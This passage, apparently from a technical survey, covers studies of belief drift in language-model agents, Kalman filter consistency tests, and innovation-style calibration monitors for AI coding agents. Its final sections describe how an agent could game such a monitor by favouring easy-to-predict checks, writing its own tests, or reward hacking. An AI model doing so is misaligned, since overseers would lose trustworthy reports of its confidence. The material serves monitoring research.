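Removing one message had little effect because others repeated the claim. Removing the selected set of messages raised correct answers from 18% to 80%, so the agents could answer correctly once the repeats were gone. The researchers chose cases in which the agents had already accepted the claim, so the 58% is not a general error rate.

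Honest agents can also keep passing on false evidence after the agent that invented it has left, as sometimes happened in *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026). Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the group less sure of the false answer but didn't lead it to the right one. The paper recommends that systems distinguish first-hand evidence from repeated claims. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) describes memory designs that do this by keeping only one of the reports that share an origin.

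### Beliefs after long conversations and reading

An agent's beliefs can change during ordinary use even when nobody plants a false claim. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task, and asked again. In some tests, two models debated a moral dilemma or whether to fulfil a risky request, or one tried to persuade the other. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words by political writers or did its own research before answering political questions. The table shows how often the stated position changed.

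| Model | After debate | After persuasion with information | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

The models' actions changed as well. After debates, GPT-5 switched sides in 40.6% of tests that inferred its position from its actions. In longer persuasion sessions, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions continued to shift.

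Some of these changes may have been reasonable, because the questions were about morals and politics, where a good argument can justify a new position without new facts. Other changes may be noise, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Earlier tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found that a single version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, respectively. GPT-5's 1.7% change after research could easily be noise, but its 54.7% change after debate is far too large to be explained that way.

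### A test that needs no correct answers

Deciding whether a change in an agent's belief was justified requires judging the evidence behind it. A statistical test avoids this by looking only at how the belief moves. If an agent is 60% sure of something but expects to be 70% sure after its next check, it should already be 70% sure. A rational belief may change a lot, but the expected change, given what the agent already knows, should be zero. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

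*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turns this property into a test. Let b be the agent's probability for a yes-or-no claim. The agent's uncertainty is b(1 − b), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Its belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in b. For a rational agent, the average movement equals the average reduction in uncertainty.

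The proof takes one line. If b′ is the next belief and its expected value is b, then

E[(b′ − b)²] = E[b′²] − b² = b(1 − b) − E[b′(1 − b′)].

The left side is the expected movement, and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. Adding up the steps gives the result for a whole task.

A correctly modelled Kalman filter follows the same rule. In the first cart example, the gain was 0.8 and the innovation's variance was 5, so the average squared correction was 0.8² × 5 = 3.2. The filter's variance fell from 4 to 0.8, also by 3.2.

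Now suppose an agent's belief follows the path 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.8, 1. Its movement is

0.3² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.31,

while its uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero. The movement is too large by 0.06, but this doesn't show that the agent is irrational, because the rule applies only to averages. A rational agent could follow this path if it received three independent clues, each favouring one answer by 4 to 1, and then learned the truth. The first clue supports the claim, the second opposes it and the third supports it. This happens about 6% of the time. If all three clues support the claim, the path is 0.5, 0.8, 0.94, 0.985, 1, and the movement is only 0.11. Over all possible paths, the average is 0.25.

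The agent that reread its note also reached 98.5%, but from only one clue. Before it learns the truth, its movement is 0.11 and its uncertainty falls by 0.23. Both figures would be unchanged if the clue had pointed the other way, so over many tasks its average movement would be less than half of what the rule requires. An observer could detect the fault without knowing any of the answers.

The result also depends on when the observer stops recording. If the record continues until the agent learns the truth, the agent's estimate falls from 98.5% to zero at the end of one task in five. Average movement then rises to about 0.31, which exceeds the 0.25 reduction in uncertainty, so the same fault appears as too much movement.

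### Limits of the movement test

A single path has to be extreme to count as evidence against rational updating. Augenblick and Rabin show in their 2019 working version that an observer can reject rational updating with 95% confidence if a belief starts at 0.5 and its movement exceeds about 2.07. The belief would have to move between 0.5 and 0.8 about two dozen times to reach that level. A single path of very small movements can never justify rejection. With many paths, an observer can test whether the average difference is zero, but Augenblick and Rabin advise doing this only when total movement is at least 3.

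One such test analysed forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people. Their beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. In a large sports prediction market, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal once rapid price changes that looked like trading noise were excluded.

Noise is a serious problem with language models, whose stated confidence can vary when the same question is repeated. If each reading has a random error with variance σ², every step adds 2σ² to the movement, because each change is calculated from two readings, both with errors. With a typical error of five percentage points, 50 steps would add 0.25, which is as much movement as a rational agent would show, on average, in going from complete uncertainty to the truth. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that errors of this size may be a fault worth detecting, rather than something to remove.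 That seems right if the agent acts on the unstable figure, but not if the noise comes only from the questioning.

A belief that never moves passes the test even if it is wrong. An agent that is 99% sure of the wrong module throughout a task has no movement and no reduction in uncertainty, so the two match. The test also misses some unjustified changes that start at 0.5. If an agent always went from 0.5 to 0.8 without any evidence, its movement would be 0.09 and its uncertainty would also fall by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16.

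### Martingale tests of language models

A related test checks directly whether an agent's current belief predicts the next change in that belief. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line to belief changes plotted against current beliefs and used its slope as the score. The slope should be zero for a rational agent. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which they call entrenchment. The rereading agent would have a strongly positive slope, because its belief goes from 80% to 94% if its clue supports the claim and from 20% to 6% if the clue opposes it.

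He et al. applied the test to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, as they reasoned step by step about future events, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. Another model read the reasoning and estimated the belief at each step. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. With a slope of 0.1, two beliefs that were ten percentage points apart would, on average, move one point further apart at each step.

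Forecasts with steeper slopes were also less accurate, but this relationship didn't appear for the conference papers. The experiments examined how models changed their beliefs as they reasoned, not how they responded to evidence they had gathered. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same principle to a model's successive answers to a question, requiring that its belief not shift systematically as it generates more answers.

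*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite fault in newer models that received data as they worked. Their beliefs moved too much, and when they thought an option was very likely, their confidence in it tended to fall later. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models proposed experiments in several rounds, for example by choosing which chemicals to combine, and received real results from existing datasets. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each option was to be part of the best combination.

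Noise alone could produce that pattern. If a reading is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, which makes the slope negative. Akke and colleagues therefore used the previous reading to estimate the slope, since its error does not affect the next change. They also subtracted an estimate of the movement that noise had added. They checked both corrections on a simulated rational agent with noisy readings. The agent appeared to overreact before correction, with excess movement of 0.024 per step, but the excess was close to zero afterwards. After correction, the language models still overreacted in every dataset the researchers analysed.

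Random reading errors push the slope down, so they can't explain the entrenchment that He and colleagues found. The two studies are compatible if models become entrenched when they have only their own reasoning to go on and overreact when new data arrives. Akke and colleagues favour this explanation, but the studies also used different models and tasks. The correction also assumes that errors in successive readings are independent, which would be false if a judge misread a model's reasoning in the same way every time.

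### Resisting drift and registering real change

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, March 2026) measures both resistance to unjustified change and response to evidence, because a test that only penalised changes of belief would reward an agent that never learned. It tests a model's picture of what a user believes, not the model's own view of the world. The benchmark contains 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 conversations each. In some conversations, the user changes position because of new evidence. In others, nothing new appears, and the benchmark checks whether the model treats the user's position as having changed. Human annotators recorded the user's actual position after each conversation.

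When the models could retrieve earlier conversations, GPT-4o scored highest for following real changes, with 0.83, but only 0.61 for resisting drift. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.79 and 0.74, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. Myakala and colleagues conclude that models which adapt readily also drift readily. These three models fit that pattern, but among the other four, those that were better at following changes were also better at resisting drift. All seven models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones.

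The drift score, which compares the direction of the model's change with the direction of the annotated change, is also flawed. If the annotators recorded no change, the formula gives a perfect score whatever the model does. Differences between models must therefore come from small annotated changes, so the evidence for a trade-off is weak. Retrieval raised the score for following real changes by 0.09 on average. It barely affected the drift score, but the same flaw makes that result hard to interpret.

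### Measuring the noise first

A finding of drift, or of no drift, means little unless the researcher knows how much the measurement varies by itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) addresses this problem for a model's dispositions, its stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Disposition drift is separate from belief drift, since a model could become more willing to take extra resources without changing its view of any fact, but the paper's method could work for measuring both.

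Kaplan first asked 40 versions and set-ups of two small models the same questions twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers was zero, so any measured difference was noise. On questions about self-interest, the test wrongly found a difference in two of the 40 cases, about as many as chance would produce. Given this noise, a real change would have to be about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings, for a test with 30 questions, each worded in six ways, to detect it four times out of five.

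Kaplan then created drift on purpose by training the models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When three quarters of the advice was harmful, Qwen3.5-9B seemed unchanged as long as it reasoned before answering. Kaplan reported no detectable drift and added a limit, saying that any change in self-interest was probably within 3 points. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave the desired answer 30 points less often, so the limit was valid only for the setting Kaplan had tested.

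Another experiment placed 100 harmful medical answers in the model's context, presented as its own earlier replies, without changing its training. Its answers about self-interest stayed within 2.5 points, although it more often ran out of space before finishing an answer. This suggests that accumulated text doesn't always change a model, at least when the text and the questions are about different subjects.

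An operator could measure belief drift by first asking fresh copies of an agent the same question several times, to see how much its confidence varies by chance, and then asking again after a long session, to see whether its confidence has changed by more than that. Detecting small changes would take many questions, because halving the smallest detectable drift requires four times as many.

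## Innovation tests: checking a filter without knowing the truth

A vehicle in flight has no record of its true position, so engineers cannot calculate NEES while a filter is in use. But the filter predicts each measurement before it arrives. If the measurements differ from the predictions by much more than the filter's calculated uncertainty, something in its model is wrong. Engineers can make this comparison without a simulator or better data obtained later.

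### Normalized innovation squared

The innovation, ν, combines the error in the predicted state with the error in the sensor. If those errors are independent, their covariances add, and the covariance of the innovation is

S = HPHᵀ + R,

where P is the prediction's covariance, R is the sensor's, and H relates the state to the measurement as before. The normalized innovation squared, or NIS, is

NIS = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν.

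For a single quantity measured directly, the NIS is ν²/(P + R). In the first cart example, the innovation was 3 m and its predicted variance was 5, so the NIS was 1.8. If the sensor had read 90 m, the NIS would have been 320.

The derivation for NEES also applies to NIS, with ν in place of the error and S in place of P. A correct filter's NIS therefore averages m, the number of quantities measured. If the errors are Gaussian, its NIS follows the chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom, so with one measured quantity it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

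The filter for the drifting offset fails this test. After 100 measurements, its next innovation is 5.05 and the predicted variance is 1/100 + 1 = 1.01, so the NIS is about 25, compared with an expected value of 1. A correct filter would produce a value that high about once in two million measurements.

NEES was about 2,450 at the same point, nearly a hundred times higher. NEES compares the error with the filter's reported standard deviation of 0.1, whereas NIS compares almost the same error with a spread of about 1, most of which is sensor noise. NIS therefore reveals the fault late. With random noise left out, NIS first exceeds 3.84 at the 40th measurement, when the error is already nearly 12 times the standard deviation the filter reports at that point.

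A noisy sensor can also hide a covariance that is far too small. If a filter reports a variance of 0.01 when the true figure is 0.1, and the sensor's variance is 1, the average NIS is only 1.09. Reliably distinguishing that from 1 would take roughly 2,000 readings.

### Whiteness

A correct filter's innovations are also uncorrelated over time, a property called whiteness. If one innovation helped predict the next, the filter could have used that pattern to predict better. *An innovations approach to least-squares estimation* (Kailath, 1968) uses this idea to derive filters. The method first converts the measurements into a white sequence, using only past data at each step, and then solves the simpler problem that remains. The conversion is reversible, so it loses no information.

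The drifting offset produces an obvious pattern. Without random noise, the innovations for measurements 101 to 103 are 5.05, 5.10 and 5.15. Anyone who had seen the first two could predict the next reading far better than the filter does.

Correlation between innovations shows whether the gain is right. For a filter like the cart's, the covariance between one innovation and the next is

P′ − K(P′ + R′),

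where P′ and R′ are the actual variances of the prediction and the sensor, and K is the gain the filter used. The result is zero only if K = P′/(P′ + R′), the correct gain for those variances.

The cart filter's gain was 0.8. If the wheels slip and the prediction's actual variance is 25, the covariance is 25 − 0.8 × 26 = 4.2, which is positive because the filter corrects too little and part of the same error appears in the next innovation. If the prediction is as good as the filter assumes but the sensor's variance is 9, the covariance is 4 − 0.8 × 13 = −6.4. The filter corrects too much, so the next innovation tends to have the opposite sign. The average NIS is too high in both cases, at 5.2 and 2.6, but the sign of the covariance distinguishes the poor motion model from the poor sensor.

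Mehra (1970), in *On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering*, proposed a test based on these correlations. From a record of N innovations, an engineer calculates

c_k = (1/N) Σ ν_i ν_(i+k) and r_k = c_k / c₀,

where k is the lag, or number of steps between the two innovations, and the sum runs from i = 1 to N − k. If the innovations are white, each r_k is approximately normal with mean zero and variance 1/N. About 95% of the values for lags of one or more should then lie within ±1.96/√N, which is ±0.196 for 100 innovations. The filter fails if too many fall outside. Alspach (1972), in *Comments on 'On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering'*, found that Mehra's test needed a modification.

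*Estimation of the stochastic properties of controlled systems* (Matisko, 2013) reports simulations in which Mehra's test performed much worse than several alternatives. One alternative adds the squares of the correlations, multiplies the total by N, and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per lag. This accounts for the size of each correlation, whereas Mehra's test counts a correlation just outside the limit the same as one near 1. Matisko also noticed that the variance of c_k falls at longer lags because fewer pairs contribute to the sum. Dividing the sum by √(N(N − k)) instead of N corrects this.

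A disturbance that lasts several steps, such as a long gust of wind, can make innovations correlated, because most filters model disturbances as independent random pushes. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) estimates how such disturbances persist by adjusting the filter's model until its innovations are as close to white as possible.

A filter can fail a whiteness test and still produce good estimates. *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) tested a filter on simulated data based on Italy's third wave of COVID-19. The innovations for vaccinations were clearly correlated, which the paper attributes to interpolation between daily figures. The filter could follow this predictable pattern, so its estimates were still accurate.

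### Averaging over a window

One NIS value is weak evidence. In *Online tests of Kalman filter consistency*, Piché (2014) simulated a filter that tracked an object's position and velocity. When either the process noise or the sensor noise had ten times the variance the filter assumed, only 27% of NIS values in each case exceeded the upper limit of the 95% range.

Engineers therefore average NIS over a moving window of recent measurements. A correct filter's innovations are independent if they are Gaussian, so the sum of W NIS values follows the chi-square distribution with W × m degrees of freedom. In Piché's simulation, averaging over windows raised detection to 63% for the excess process noise and 66% for the excess sensor noise. Piché describes the windows as five steps long but gives limits that correspond to ten, so it is unclear which length produced these figures.

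A longer window detects smaller faults but responds more slowly. Suppose a sensor deteriorates and the innovations suddenly have four times their predicted variance. The table shows the chance of detecting this once the window contains only readings taken after the change, if the engineer allows one false alarm per million checks, or about one a day at ten checks a second.

| Window | Average NIS that triggers an alarm | Chance of detection |
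|---|---|---|
| 1 reading | 23.9 | 1.4% |
| 10 readings | 4.7 | 30% |
| 50 readings | 2.3 | 99% |

The 50-reading window takes five seconds to fill. If the fault lasts only one second, ten bad readings and 40 good ones give an expected average of 1.6, which is below the threshold. Allowing more false alarms would make detection faster. If 5% of checks gave a false alarm, the ten-reading window would detect the fault 92% of the time, but an operator would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

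*Real-time Estimator of Actuator Control and Health (REACH)* (2026), which describes a filter for an eel-inspired soft robot, sets a lower limit on the average as well as an upper one. It treats an average below the lower limit as a sign that the filter is too conservative, and uses both limits to tune the filter's noise settings.

To detect a steady bias, averaging the innovations can work better than averaging their squares, because positive and negative noise cancels but the bias doesn't. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* (2026) uses a moving average of the innovations to detect unexpected disturbances to undersea cables.

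With the slower drift described earlier, 0.01 per step, the NIS averages about 1.32 over measurements 101 to 125. That is inside the 95% range for 25 measurements, 0.52 to 1.63, so the NIS test would detect the drift only about one time in five. The average innovation over the same measurements is about 0.57, nearly three times the 0.2 that noise would typically produce, and a test of that average would detect the drift about four times in five.

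### Piché's equivalences and a new test

Piché showed that three other ways of checking a filter's model are equivalent to the NIS test.

- **Surprise.** The filter's prediction and its covariance imply a probability distribution for the next measurement. A Bayesian check asks how far into the tails of that distribution the actual measurement falls, which is the same question as whether NIS is extreme.
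- **An extra parameter.** An engineer can add an unknown factor that scales the filter's variances and estimate it from the measurement. If the engineer starts with no preference for any value, checking whether a factor of 1 is still plausible gives the NIS test again.
- **Residuals.** The residual is the difference between the measurement and the filter's corrected estimate. In the first cart example, it is 53 − 52.4 = 0.6 m, and its predicted variance is 0.2. Its normalized square is 0.36/0.2 = 1.8, the same as the NIS. Piché adapted this check from one that Richard Gibbs published in 2013.

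An engineer who ran all four checks on the same measurement would therefore have only one piece of evidence.

Piché also proposed a new test of how well the corrected estimate would predict a repeat of the measurement. The score is the squared residual divided by P⁺ + R, where P⁺ is the variance after the correction. For the cart, this is 0.36/(0.8 + 1) = 0.2. The filter has already moved its estimate toward the measurement, so the score can never exceed the NIS.

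In the tracking simulation, the new test rejected the correct filter 59% of the time, so much of its advantage over NIS in detecting filters that assumed too much noise came from a tendency to reject any filter. When the actual process noise variance was a tenth of the assumed value, the new test detected the fault in 91% of windows, compared with 2% for NIS. For sensor noise, the figures were 99% and 14%. The new test almost never gave a high reading when the filter was overconfident.

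With only one measured quantity, the new score is the NIS multiplied by a number that depends on P and R. For the cart, that number is one ninth. The new score therefore adds no information to the NIS about a single measurement, and the difference in performance comes from where the acceptance limits fall.

The new test is more useful with redundant sensors. When Piché simulated five independent position measurements at every step, the new test rejected the correct filter only 8% of the time. It detected an overstated sensor variance 92% of the time, compared with 56% for NIS. When a filter has many measurements at once, the disagreement among them shows how noisy the sensors are, and the new score depends mainly on that disagreement. Neither test detected a wrong process noise setting more than 30% of the time.

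### Wrong noise settings that cancel

NIS depends on the sum of the prediction variance and the sensor variance, so an error in one can offset an error in the other. Suppose a filter tracks a quantity that moves randomly at each step, and its designer assumes too little process noise and too much sensor noise. Once the filter has settled, its gain is 0.2 and its variances are as follows.

| Variance | Filter's value | Actual value |
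|---|---|---|
| Process noise | 0.2 | 1 |
| Sensor noise | 4 | 2 |
| Prediction error | 1 | 3 |
| Innovation | 5 | 5 |
| Error after correction | 0.8 | 2 |

The average NIS is exactly 1, and if the noise is Gaussian, each value follows the correct chi-square distribution. Yet the filter reports less than half its actual error variance. The estimate is also worse than it would be with the correct settings, which would give a gain of 0.5 and an error variance of 1 after correction.

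The whiteness test detects this fault. The covariance between successive innovations is 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 2, so their correlation is 0.4, about twice the limit for a record of 100 innovations.

A whiteness test alone isn't enough either. If the designer had set both noise variances to a quarter of their actual values, the gain would be correct and the innovations would be white, but the average NIS would be 4. Engineers therefore need to check both the size of the innovations and their correlation over time.

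The example of tracking in two dimensions described earlier, by Chen and colleagues, shows errors cancelling between measurements instead. When the noise settings are wrong, NIS becomes a weighted sum,

w₁b₁² + w₂b₂²,

where b₁ and b₂ are standard normal variables, if the innovations average zero. In a correct filter, both weights are 1. In the badly tuned one, the average NIS of 2 and variance of about 5.75 imply weights of roughly 1.66 and 0.34, which still add up to 2.

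This is why Chen and colleagues conclude that passing a chi-square test doesn't prove that a filter is well tuned. Checking the variance of the scores would catch the two-axis example but not the example in the table, where each score has the correct distribution. Forsling and colleagues apply their matrix method to windows of innovations, and this would also separate the two axes.

Chen and colleagues also test the filter over several prediction intervals. In the table's example, if the filter received only every second measurement, the prediction error would have longer to grow and the average NIS would rise to about 1.2. In a simulation of a weight on a spring, an automatic tuning method using one interval gave a median process noise setting of 3.02, when the correct value was 1. A newer method using two intervals gave 1.00, although it also searched for the settings differently.

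Innovations may not contain enough information to determine every noise setting. Mehra's method for estimating Q works only if Q has fewer unknown entries than the number of states multiplied by the number of measured quantities. With six states and one measured quantity, Q can have 21 different entries, but Mehra's method can estimate at most five. About fifty years later, *On the Identification of Noise Covariances and Adaptive Kalman Filtering* reported that researchers still disagreed about exactly when such estimation is possible.

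### Errors that do not reach the measurements

Both innovation tests can miss an error that doesn't change the difference between the measurements and the predictions. Suppose a sensor measures a fixed distance but always reads 8 m too high, with random noise of variance 1. The filter's estimate settles 8 m above the true distance and predicts the next biased reading correctly. The innovations are white and the average NIS is 1. But after 100 readings the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.1 m, so its NEES is about 6,400.

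No number of readings from this sensor would reveal the bias, because an unbiased sensor measuring a longer distance would produce the same data. The bias is unobservable, like the direction of north for the mapping vehicle described earlier. *A View of Three Decades of Linear Filtering Theory* (Kailath, 1974) describes Kalman's proof that, under conditions that include observability, the effects of a wrong starting estimate and of rounding errors eventually die out. Without observability, an error can persist without appearing in any innovation.

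*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel, 2026) describes a filter whose NIS and NEES gave opposite results. The study simulated a mobile phone network that tracks a drone using the signals the drone reflects. A phone-like device transmits, and a base station measures the length of the reflected path, how quickly that length changes, and the direction of the reflection. These measurements cannot determine the drone's height, so the filter assumes a fixed height and estimates only horizontal position and velocity.

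| Test | Average | Expected for a consistent filter |
|---|---|---|
| NIS | 0.55 | 3 |
| NEES | 23.29 | 4 |

From the innovations alone, the filter looked much too conservative. In fact, its covariance was about six times too small for its errors.

Gurung and colleagues blame a bias in the path measurement for part of this. The measured path was consistently about 8 m too short, but the measurements varied by only about 2.3 m around that bias. The filter was set for a typical error of 8 m, so the measurements agreed with its predictions better than that setting implied, which helps to explain the low NIS. It also treated the errors as independent, so each new measurement reduced its reported uncertainty while the shared bias remained. The tracker discarded measurements far from its predictions, which may also have lowered the NIS. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in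 Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) shows that discarding such measurements lowers the average NIS even in a correct filter.

The other cause they give is the filter's simplified model, which assumes a fixed height and constant velocity. The assumed height of 55 m was correct in the main test. When they changed it to 15 m, the typical error in one horizontal direction rose from 7.3 m to 33.7 m, although the measurements were just as accurate.

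Changing the assumed measurement noise, R, could not correct both scores. Increasing R would make the filter less overconfident and lower NEES, but it would push NIS further below 3. Reducing R would raise NIS but make NEES worse. Gurung and colleagues conclude that the filter's uncertainty should not be used to reject measurements or to combine its estimate with others.

Gurung and colleagues made height observable by changing the equipment. Adding a second transmitter gave the filter another reflected path, and in five runs its final height estimates averaged 55.3 m, close to the true 55 m. In separate runs, they instead gave the base station an antenna that could measure vertical angles. The final estimates all fell between 48.9 m and 49.3 m, about 6 m too low. Comparing the runs would not have revealed this bias, but they could measure it because the simulation recorded the drone's true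 height.

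## Monitoring AI agents by comparing predictions with observations

During a single task, a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, such as running a command or a test, and it could predict the result of each. If its predictions failed more often than its stated confidence implied, an operator would have evidence of overconfidence while the agent was still working.

This argument for using innovation tests on agents has four premises:

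- The agent states a prediction before it observes the result.
- The prediction carries a probability.
- The result does not depend on what the agent believes.
- The errors that matter show up in the results.

A Kalman filter normally meets the first three, but some errors never appear in its innovations, such as the constant error from the sensor that always read 8 m too high. A coding agent can fall short on all four.

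### Stating the prediction first

Agents built on language models don't normally write down what they expect a tool call to return. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent trained to do this. Before each call, the agent summarises the state of the code in a sentence, predicts whether the check it is about to run will pass, and marks whether it trusts the prediction. A program then compares the prediction with the result. The prediction has to come first because an agent that explained itself afterwards could describe almost any result as expected.

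Writing predictions takes extra text and may change how the agent works. In this case the change seems to have helped. The model trained with predictions solved 57.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, about six percentage points more than a matched version trained without them.

Researchers may also be able to read predictions that an agent hasn't stated. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of two models. The probes predicted whether the current code would pass its tests, with an AUROC of up to 0.83, and predicted the results of edits better than chance up to 25 steps before the agent made them. An operator could use such a probe as a second signal, but it wouldn't test the agent's reported confidence.

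### Attaching a probability

An agent that is 60% sure should be wrong four times in ten, so a failed prediction is not in itself a sign of overconfidence. In *As Expected?*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) had agents write the expected result of each action in words, for example that a glass cup would end up in the oven. If the oven turns out to be closed, the expectation was wrong, but it doesn't indicate how surprised the agent should be. Their method also skips actions whose results are too hard to predict, such as looking around a room. An operator could include these actions if the agent gave probabilities for their possible results.

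The agent in *ANTE* has two levels of confidence, trust and abstain. During training, a correct trusted prediction earns a reward, and a wrong one brings a penalty q/(1 − q) times as large, where q is a target accuracy. With a target of 80%, the penalty is four times the reward, so trusting has a positive average reward only when the prediction is more than 80% likely to be right. But abstaining also brings a penalty. If that penalty is half the reward for a correct prediction, trusting is the better choice above 70%. "Trust" therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, and an operator who wants to test calibration needs a numerical confidence estimate.

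The agent's estimate must also be about something a program can check. "This step is correct" is a poor choice because, as *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out, many different sequences of actions can solve the same task. In that paper, the agent instead estimates at every step the chance that the whole task will succeed. This is well defined but gives only one result per task to compare with the estimates, whereas "This command will finish without an error" can be checked after every call.

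The confidence an agent states may not be what drives its decisions, and the experiments on stated confidence described earlier give reason to worry about this. But an operator who uses stated confidence to decide which patches to review needs it to be right, whatever the model computes internally.

### Results that the agent does not control

The agent usually chooses which checks to run, just as a navigator chooses when to take a position fix. This is acceptable unless the agent's belief affects the reading.

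An agent's predictions can match its observations even when its understanding of the task is wrong, for example if it writes its own tests. It might wrongly think that a discount applies before tax instead of after, and write both a patch and a test that contain this mistake. If it then predicted with 95% confidence that the test would pass, the prediction would be correct even though the patch was wrong. A filter that checks its estimates against sensor readings would have the same problem if the sensor copied the estimates.

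*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) compares two ways of using a model to judge whether a program is correct. One measures how likely the model is to write programs that behave the same way, and the other measures how many of the model's own tests the program passes. The two measures disagree in current frontier models, though they would agree if a model's programs and tests reflected the same beliefs. A program's pass rate on the model's own tests therefore can't be treated directly as the probability that the program is correct.

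An operator can avoid much of this problem by counting only checks that existed before the task began or that someone other than the agent wrote, and by preventing the agent from editing them. Fewer results would then count, so the test would take longer to detect a fault.

### Errors that reach the results

An agent can be wrong about the cause of a fault even when every command behaves as the agent predicted. The breaches of company policy described at the beginning, for example, usually produced no signal. Zhu and colleagues warn that an agent can still follow a wrong strategy or make irreversible errors when its observations match its expectations.

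*ANTE* uses a repository of 242 tests to illustrate the problem. One test fails because the program reads dates incorrectly. An agent changes the output of the date function, and the test then passes, as predicted. But other parts of the program use the same function, and the change breaks one of their tests, so a prediction that all 242 tests would pass would have been wrong.

An operator can make the monitor more sensitive by asking the agent to predict results that would differ if an important belief were false. If the agent thinks a fault is in the login module, it could predict whether disabling the module will make the error disappear. Predicting that a file will open would not test this belief, because the file opens wherever the fault is. Even well-chosen predictions won't reveal faults that appear only after weeks of use. A high rate of failed predictions is good evidence of overconfidence,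 but a low rate is much weaker evidence that the agent understands its task.

### Training against the monitor

If a developer rewards an agent for predictions that match the results, the agent might learn to predict better, but it might also learn to run only checks whose results are obvious.

Scoring rules that reward honesty don't stop an agent from favouring events that are easy to predict. Under the Brier score, an agent does best on any given event by reporting the probability it actually believes. But an honest 50% prediction about an informative test has an average penalty of 0.25, compared with about 0.01 for an honest 99% prediction about a trivial command. If training minimised the average penalty, the agent would have a reason to avoid the informative test.

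Ge and colleagues let the agent abstain because rewarding accuracy alone would encourage it to guess. They use the results of running real code because earlier methods that used another model as a judge were prone to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get the reward without doing what the developer intended. During training, the share of correct predictions rose from 44% to 69%, but a switch to easier checks could have caused part of that rise. The higher success rate on programming tasks suggests the agent learned something more useful, but it doesn't measure how informative the checks were.

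A developer can address the objection by separating training from monitoring. For example, an operator could select some checks at random, ask the agent to predict their results, and never train on those predictions. The agent could still learn from other training to make predictions that look good, but it could not improve its record by choosing easy checks.

### Counting successes

Suppose the premises hold well enough, and an agent gives each of 200 tool calls a 90% chance of success. If 160 succeed, the agent's stated confidence is clearly too high. For a calibrated agent, the expected number of successes would be 180, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 4.2. The observed number is 4.7 standard deviations lower, and the binomial probability of 160 or fewer successes is about one in 60,000.

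The calculation also works when the stated probabilities differ. If pᵢ is the probability the agent gives to call i, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the operator computes

z = Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ) / √Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Each difference yᵢ − pᵢ is an innovation, and z is the sum of the innovations divided by the predicted standard deviation of that sum. If the agent is calibrated and there are many calls, z is roughly normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

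The results don't have to be independent, provided the agent sees each one before it states the next probability. If a server goes down and ten calls fail in a row, a good forecaster would lower its confidence after the first few. An agent that kept stating 90% would be overconfident, and the test should count that as an error.

Faults can cancel each other out, as they do between a filter's noise settings. Suppose 100 of the 200 calls are difficult and 80 of them succeed, while the other 100 are trivial and all succeed. If the agent assigns every call a 90% chance of success, its expected total of 180 successes matches the actual total. Testing the two kinds of call separately would reveal the fault, because the 80 successes on difficult calls are 3.3 standard deviations below the expected 90.

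### A test that can stop at any time

The test above is valid if the operator decides beforehand to look once, after 200 calls. An operator who instead recalculated z after every call and raised an alarm the first time it looked significant would eventually raise a false one. Farran (2026) notes in *When Your Model Stops Working* that someone who checks a model's calibration every day for a year, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate, is almost certain to get a false alarm.

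A betting scheme solves this problem. The operator starts with a capital of 1 and bets, at odds set by the agent's own probabilities, that the true success rate is 80% rather than the 90% the agent predicts. Each success multiplies the capital by 0.8/0.9, or 8/9, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. The operator raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20.

If the agent's 90% estimate is correct, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 8/9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1, so the game is fair. The chance of ever turning 1 into 20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, no matter how long the operator watches or how often they check.

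If the true success rate is 80%, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by

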